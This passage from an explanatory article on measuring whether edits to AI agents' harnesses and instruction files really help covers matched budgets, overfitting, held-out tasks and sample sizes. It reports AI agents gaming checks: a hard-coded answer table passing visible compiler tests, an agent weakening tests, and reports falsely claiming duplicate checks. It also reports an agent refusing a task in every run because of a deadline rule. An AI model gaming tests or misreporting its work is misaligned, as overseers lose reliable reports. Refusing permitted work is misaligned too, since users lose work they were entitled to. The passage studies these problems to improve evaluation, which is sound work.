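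Rules can also interact. In one pair, the first rule alone lowered the success rate by 17 points, but adding the second cancelled the loss. An owner should therefore test a rule inside the full instruction file that the agent will use.

### Rules that outlive their failures

A rule that once helped can become unnecessary when the model improves. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) studied a private collection of documents and scripts that AI agents edited daily. Over six weeks, the rules grew from about 4,900 words in total to 15,100. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then restored copies of the collection from just before five past fixes and had agents repeat the original tasks with and without each fix, three times each way.

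One written rule required the agent to check the newest log entry before quoting a decision. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this in all six runs, including the three without the rule. Another rule was meant to stop agents from overestimating how long a task would take, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 overestimated in two of three runs with the rule and two of three without it. A program that rejected outdated numbers in the documentation did better. The error occurred in all three runs without the program and in neither of the two completed runs with it. These samples are tiny, and even the difference with the program isn't statistically significant (p = 0.10).

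The experiment also shows how another rule can spoil such a test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused the time-estimate task in all six runs because it was following a different rule, which was to avoid inessential work close to a deadline. The restored files contained old deadlines that looked imminent according to the computer's clock.

A test can't measure a rule's benefit if the failure the rule is meant to prevent wouldn't occur even without the rule. One of the five fixes was a program that blocks a destructive command, but no agent tried to run the command, so the test couldn't show whether the block was still needed. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* has a similar limit. It tested a file of security rules on coding agents and found none of the kinds of bugs it looked for, with or without the file.

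Repeating old failures is cheap enough to do whenever the model changes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 main runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

### A worked example

Suppose the billing agent also prepares invoices, and its owner wants to test the line "Before sending an invoice, check for duplicate items and remove them." The owner builds 200 test invoices: 100 in which an order appears twice by mistake, and 100 in which the customer really bought the same item twice. The agent processes all 200 once with the old instruction file and once with the new line added, using the same model, tools and date.

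The owner takes the number of checks from the event record, compares the finished invoices with the correct ones, and counts how many reports contain a claim that the agent checked for duplicates. The last three columns show possible results with the new line, each leading to a different decision.

| | Old file | Keep | Rewrite | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices checked (of 200) | 130 | 190 | 190 | 128 |
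| Real duplicates removed (of 100) | 62 | 81 | 82 | 63 |
| Genuine purchases deleted (of 100) | 3 | 4 | 21 | 3 |
| Reports that claim a check (of 200) | 130 | 190 | 190 | 195 |

The new line is worth keeping because the agent checks more invoices and removes 19 more duplicates, with almost no additional damage. Suppose 24 invoices changed from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. If the line had no effect, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 times. The owner should also try an irrelevant line of the same length. If that line produces the same gain, the improvement didn't come from the instruction to check for duplicates.

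The agent follows the line, but it also deletes 21 genuine purchases because the line doesn't define a duplicate. The owner should rewrite the line, for example as "Remove an item only if another item has the same order number," and then test the new wording, preferably on new invoices.

The new rule is worth deleting. With it, the agent checks no more invoices than before and corrects only one more, but it now claims a check in 195 reports. At least 67 of those claims are false. If the loop scored the reports, adding the rule would be a cosmetic edit.

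Results can also be less clear. Suppose the agent removes 66 duplicates instead of 62, doing better on 14 invoices and worse on ten. The gain is four percentage points, but a 90% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +12. The difference isn't significant, but that doesn't show that the line is useless. To show that, the owner would need an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole interval lies within limits too small to matter. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) notes that such tests are rare in evaluations of agents.

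If the owner had decided beforehand to keep the line only for a gain of at least five points, 100 invoices would be too few to tell whether it met that threshold. With 1,000 invoices and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 1.5 and 6.5 points. The owner would then know that the line helps, but not whether it helps by at least five points.

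## How can a real gain be told from extra attempts and overfitting?

The score can mislead even if the owner has blocked every route to a cosmetic gain, so that the logs are complete and the agent can't change the tests that decide whether it solved a task. If the agent has a 60% chance of solving any task, the loop might try 20 edits that have no effect on its ability, running each one once on 100 tasks. By chance alone, the number of solved tasks varies with a standard deviation of 4.9, so the best of the 20 edits solves about 69 on average. A report that the score rose from 60 to 69 would give accurate numbers, but the agent would be no better at the tasks.

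A rerun would reveal this kind of luck but not two other causes of a misleading gain. The loop may have had more attempts at each task than the agent it is compared with, or its edits may help only on the tasks used to choose them.

### Equal numbers of attempts

An agent with a 30% chance of solving a task has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five attempts. A loop with five rounds gives the agent five attempts at every task, so a fair comparison also gives the unedited agent five attempts.

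Wang and colleagues made this matched-budget comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. Three models worked on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five attempts per task. The researchers compared four ways of using those attempts:

- parallel sampling, which makes five separate attempts with the original harness and picks one
- sequential refinement, where each attempt builds on a summary of the previous one
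- harness evolution, where a model revises one harness for all tasks after each round
- harness scaling, where a model revises a separate harness for each task.

The table gives the average percentage over the three models and two runs. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single answer, and pass@5 is the share of tasks solved in at least one of five attempts.

| Method | Without test results, pass@1 | With test results, pass@1 | With test results, pass@5 |
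|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without test results, the model had to choose among its own five answers, and even this worked better than evolving the harness.

Parallel sampling's pass@1 of 82.0 is in effect a best-of-five figure, because with test results the method returns any attempt that passes the official tests. Harness evolution's 69.7 isn't selected this way, so the 12-point gap exaggerates how much worse the evolved harness is. On pass@5, where every method gets five chances, harness evolution is three points behind parallel sampling and eight behind sequential refinement. On new work, an owner can only pick the best of five attempts this way if someone has already written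 the tests.

The best measure of the evolved harness itself is the rise from 67.6 to 69.7, which is small enough to be chance. With GPT-5.4 mini, the same original harness scored 59.4% in one experiment and 56.9% in the other. Doubling the budget to ten attempts, which the researchers tried only with Claude Opus 4.6, also gave harness evolution no clear advantage.

### Performance on new tasks

Wang and colleagues then split the benchmark into 45 tasks for developing edits, 10 for choosing among the resulting harnesses, and 34 for the final measurement. The average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2% with both the original harness and the evolved one. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

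This result makes a large general improvement unlikely, but it is weaker evidence of the severe overfitting that the researchers infer from it. Harness evolution had gained only 2.1 points on the tasks it was tuned on, so there was little gain to lose, and 34 tasks are far too few to distinguish two points from zero. The choice of harness was also partly luck, since each of the ten validation tasks was worth ten percentage points.

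The edits are more revealing. In harness scaling, the editor mostly wrote fixes for particular tasks. For a task about counting tokens in a dataset, it added the dataset's configuration and column names to the prompt. After an agent weakened the tests in another task, the editor added a rule against doing so, along with a model solution. Such notes are to be expected when a method edits a harness for one task, and most of them would be useless on other tasks. The editor of the shared harness wrote more general advice, such as producing the required files early, but this didn't raise the average on new tasks.

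A developer of the coding agent goose warns in *Self-improving agents still need humans* (2026) that an agent left alone might write one skill per benchmark task. His team therefore has a person look across several failures and decide on the general lesson before the agent changes anything.

Other studies have found gains that carry over to new tasks. *Raven* (2026) cites experiments with HarnessBank, a method whose evolved harnesses solved more of the withheld tasks on all seven benchmarks. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran evolved harnesses unchanged on benchmarks that the loop had never used. A coding harness that gained 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 gained 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified. For engineering design, the gains were 4.9 points on the original benchmark and 4.3 on the new one. Four earlier methods also did well on the tasks they were tuned on, but kept little of that gain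 on other office-work benchmarks, and several scored below the original harness. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evolved harness for long research tasks helped most on the three tasks used to develop it. It also helped on new tasks of the same kind, but did not clearly help on unrelated ones.

Xia and colleagues' loop has two safeguards that an owner could copy. A model reads each edit before the test and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other details of the benchmark. The researchers also run the unchanged harness repeatedly at the start to measure how much its score varies by chance. A new version can score below the best so far by no more than that variation. Because each version is compared with the best score so far, small losses can't accumulate as they can under SEAL's hidden audit.

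### Games with room for improvement

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* also contains a strong result in favour of editing the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of visual games in which players must discover the rules and the goal. A game's score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many moves it needs compared with a human. Wang and colleagues used the 25 public games, allowed up to 2,000 moves in each, and let the agent revise its harness as it played.

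| What the agent could edit | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and hooks | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The agents rarely wrote hooks, which are rules that run automatically at certain events. Full editing raised the score by about 80% for both models. With Claude, full editing beat the fixed harness in 19 games, did worse in four and tied in two. If editing made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 400.

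In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading small symbols that it had to compare. When it could edit only its memory, it completed one of six levels in 1,415 moves. When it could also write tools, it wrote a program to compare the symbols pixel by pixel and won the game in 256 moves. The improvement can't be cosmetic, because the game itself determines the score.

The budget, however, limited moves but not computation. Claude read, wrote or ran parts of its harness about 169 times per game without using up the budget, so some of the gain may come from this extra work between moves. On five longer simulation games from the EdgeBench benchmark, both methods had the same 12 hours, including time spent on edits, and the gain was 11%. The games and starting harnesses also differed, so we can't tell how much of the difference in gain comes from the stricter budget.

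These edits also needed to work only in the game being played. That is enough if the agent has one long, difficult job, but it is not evidence that an edit to a general instruction file will help with later tasks. The researchers deliberately picked models for which the games were hard but not impossible. The developers of the starting harness report perfect scores on all 25 games when it runs with the newer Claude Opus 5, so edits could not raise the score any further.

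### Good edits that the agent doesn't use

A useful edit can also fail a test because the agent ignores it. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as editors and six as task-solving agents. The editors could change skills and, on one benchmark, prompts and memories, so the study comes closer than most to testing edits to plain-language instruction files. It scored each attempt before the editor saw it, so a harness could never contain notes on the task used to test it.

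The choice of editor made little difference. On each of the three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst editors differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. On SkillsBench, edits by the small model Qwen3.5-9B raised the success rate by 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for edits by Claude Opus 4.6.

The choice of agent mattered much more. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B started at 20.7% and gained 19.3 points. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 74.2% and gained only 2.6, perhaps because it had less room to improve. But Qwen3-32B, which had the most room, started at 3.6% and gained just 4.4.

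On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 96%. In runs where a skill was loaded, a grading model judged that Qwen followed it 14% of the time and Claude 76%. An owner who tests a new instruction should therefore check the event record to see whether the agent opened the file, because an unchanged score can't show whether the instruction is good if the agent never opened it.

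These gains are also subject to selection, because Lin and colleagues tried each agent with three editors and reported the largest gain. Even if no edit had any effect, the best of three results would on average be 0.85 standard deviations above zero. Selection might explain Claude's gain of 2.6 points, but Qwen3-235B's gain of 19.3 is much too large for that. The pattern of small gains at both ends also does not hold on SkillsBench, where Qwen3-32B and Claude Opus 4.6 both gained 5.8 points.

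### Visible and hidden tests

Besides new tasks, an owner can use new tests of the same task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building 30 programs, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system of about 110,000. The agents wrote software rather than editing their own harness, but a search loop used visible tests to choose which version to keep.

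The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. A database might pass separate tests for joining two tables and for grouping rows, yet fail when a query asks for both. The researchers measure the gap:

gap = visible tests passed (%) − hidden tests passed (%)

Every model scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, so those scores barely distinguished good programs from bad ones. The gap was larger for weaker models and longer programs. Its 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length, but length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

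In one run, the agent had to write a compiler for the C programming language, and the search had to choose between these two versions:

| Version | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A real compiler of 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| A 2,900-line table of stored answers | 97% | 0% |

The second version recognised the visible test programs and printed answers that the agent had prepared with an existing compiler. The search kept it.

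Zhao and colleagues call every positive gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, which is too broad. Combining features is harder than handling them one at a time, so an incomplete program that doesn't exploit the tests will usually have a gap too. The researchers found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most gaps came from features that didn't work together or from missed special cases. Some hidden tests also cover things that the visible ones leave out. A C compiler that Claude wrote under human supervision passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs, which none of the tests used during its development had checked for.

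Adding harder tests to the visible set shrank the gap from 35 points to 9 for an SQL database but widened it by 25 points for the C compiler. The database task has only 11 hidden tests, so a single test accounts for about nine points.

More searching widened the gap in an earlier study by the same team, in which agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The visible measure was speed in isolation, and the hidden one was speed in a full training run. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after ten steps and by 57.8 after 100. The researchers also had the agent review its own history for signs of gaming. When each step had a 15% chance of triggering a review, the rate of visible-only improvement fell from 78.5% to 61.5%. It didn't fall with a 10% or 20% chance, so the benefit at 15% may well have been luck.

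### Scores of an agent's descendants

A loop also uses the score to decide which version to develop further. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a coding agent's own score predicts the best score among its descendants, using two earlier systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, and two sets of programming tasks. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.44, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none. The highest accounts for about 19% of the variation in the descendants' best scores.

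Their alternative is to pool the results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade:

clade score = tasks passed by the whole group / tasks attempted by the whole group

Suppose agent A solves six of ten tasks and each of its three descendants solves five. Agent B solves five, and each of its three descendants solves seven. A's own score is higher, but its clade score is 21/40 (53%), while B's is 26/40 (65%). The Huxley-Gödel Machine would more often develop B's line.

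After the researchers removed the results that overlapped with the outcome they were predicting, the clade score's correlation with that outcome was 0.78 on one set of tasks and 0.63 on the other. Both correlations are weighted toward agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the first falls to 0.51, not far above the better earlier system's 0.44. Part of the clade score's advantage probably comes from its larger number of results, since a score based on a few tasks is noisy and predicts poorly.

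The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% of 60 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's best solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. On 207 tasks that the search had never used, the success rate rose from 34.8% for the starting agent to 40.1%. This gain of 11 tasks is encouraging, but it is only about one standard error if the runs were independent.

A clade score doesn't protect against cosmetic edits. Descendants inherit an edit that inflates the score, so the whole group looks promising.

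### How many tasks are enough?

In the 100-task example, edit B ("Do not mention tests") raised the visible score from 70% to 100% without improving the work. Edit A ("Run the tests before reporting") raised the share of tasks solved from 60% to 66%. Let p₁ be the rate before an edit and p₂ the rate after it. If all runs are independent, each version needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

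tasks. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that an edit with no effect appears to have one in 5% of tests. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting the gain if it is real. The formula is an approximation that treats the measured rates as normally distributed.

For edit B, the approximation gives 7.84 × 0.21 / 0.09, or about 18 tasks. It is poor when a rate reaches 100%, but an exact calculation gives 21, so about 20 is right. For edit A, the approximation gives 7.84 × 0.464 / 0.0036, or about 1,000 tasks. With only 100 tasks per version, the owner would have about a 14% chance of detecting A's improvement.

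Confirming the real gain therefore takes about 50 times as much testing as confirming the cosmetic one. A significance test can show that the score rose, but not whether the work improved.

The owner can reduce the 1,000 by giving both versions the same tasks. Tasks that both solve or both fail then cancel out, and only those with different results matter. If d is the share of such tasks, the approximation becomes

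n = 7.84 × d / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Tasks only A solves | Tasks only the original solves | d | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | 10% | about 220 |
| 13% | 7% | 20% | about 440 |
| 26% | 20% | 47% (rounded; as with unrelated runs) | about 1,000 |

The owner won't know d in advance but can get a rough lower limit by running the original version twice, because some results change even when the version doesn't. Running 200 tasks five times reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but the owner still learns about only 200 tasks, so it isn't equivalent to running 1,000 tasks once.

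Testing many edits further increases the number of tasks needed. A useless edit has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better, so with 20 useless edits the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The usual correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of edits. For edit A, with independent runs, correcting for 20 edits raises the number of tasks needed from about 1,000 to about 1,900.

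If the important cases are rare, the total number of tasks is a poor guide to how reliable a score is. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a loop that rewrote prompts for finding symptoms in patient records. Only 3% of the patients had brain fog after COVID, and at one point the system was 95% accurate without finding any of them. Answering "no" for everyone would have scored 97%. From one round to the next, the share of real cases the system found varied between all and none. Small numbers could explain part of this, because 100 records would contain only about three cases. The researchers got the best results by letting the loop finish and then picking the best round. That is reasonable, but the performance reported for that round should be measured on patients whose records weren't used to choose it.

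### How a held-out set wears out

Held-out tasks lose their value if the loop keeps using them to make decisions. Suppose the owner sets aside 100 tasks that the editor never sees, but the loop keeps any edit that raises the score on them. The loop tries 20 edits. Each edit helps with some kinds of task and hurts with others, and these effects cancel over all possible tasks. They don't cancel exactly on these 100, so each edit raises or lowers the score by a few tasks, with a standard deviation of two.

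The loop keeps the ten or so edits that happen to raise the score, each by about 1.6 tasks on average. If the effects add up, the score rises by about 16 tasks. A rerun on the same 100 tasks would confirm the gain, because the surviving edits do suit those tasks. On 100 new tasks, the agent would do no better than at the start.

This could happen without anyone looking at a trace or an answer, because every decision to keep or drop an edit depended a little on those 100 tasks, and the small effects accumulated in the harness. The same effect could occur with the second set of tasks in Zhang and colleagues' *Self-Harness*.

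The standard remedy is a third set of tasks that the owner uses only once, after the loop has finished. If the owner changes the harness because the result is disappointing, that set has become part of the selection, and the next measurement needs new tasks.

Another option is to confirm each promising edit on fresh tasks. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a loop that first runs the old and new versions on the same set of at least five tasks, chosen for their relevance to the edit. If the new version looks better, the loop runs both on a second batch that repeats at most two tasks. The evolved harnesses did better on separate test tasks, with average gains of 7.6% to 13.6% across three coding agents. But each loop had only 30 tasks to draw on, so it would run out of unused ones after a handful of edits.

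The billing agent's owner has a steadier supply of new test cases, since next month's invoices don't exist yet when the loop chooses an edit. Someone still has to work out the correct amounts independently, because an invoice can be wrong even if nobody has complained about it.
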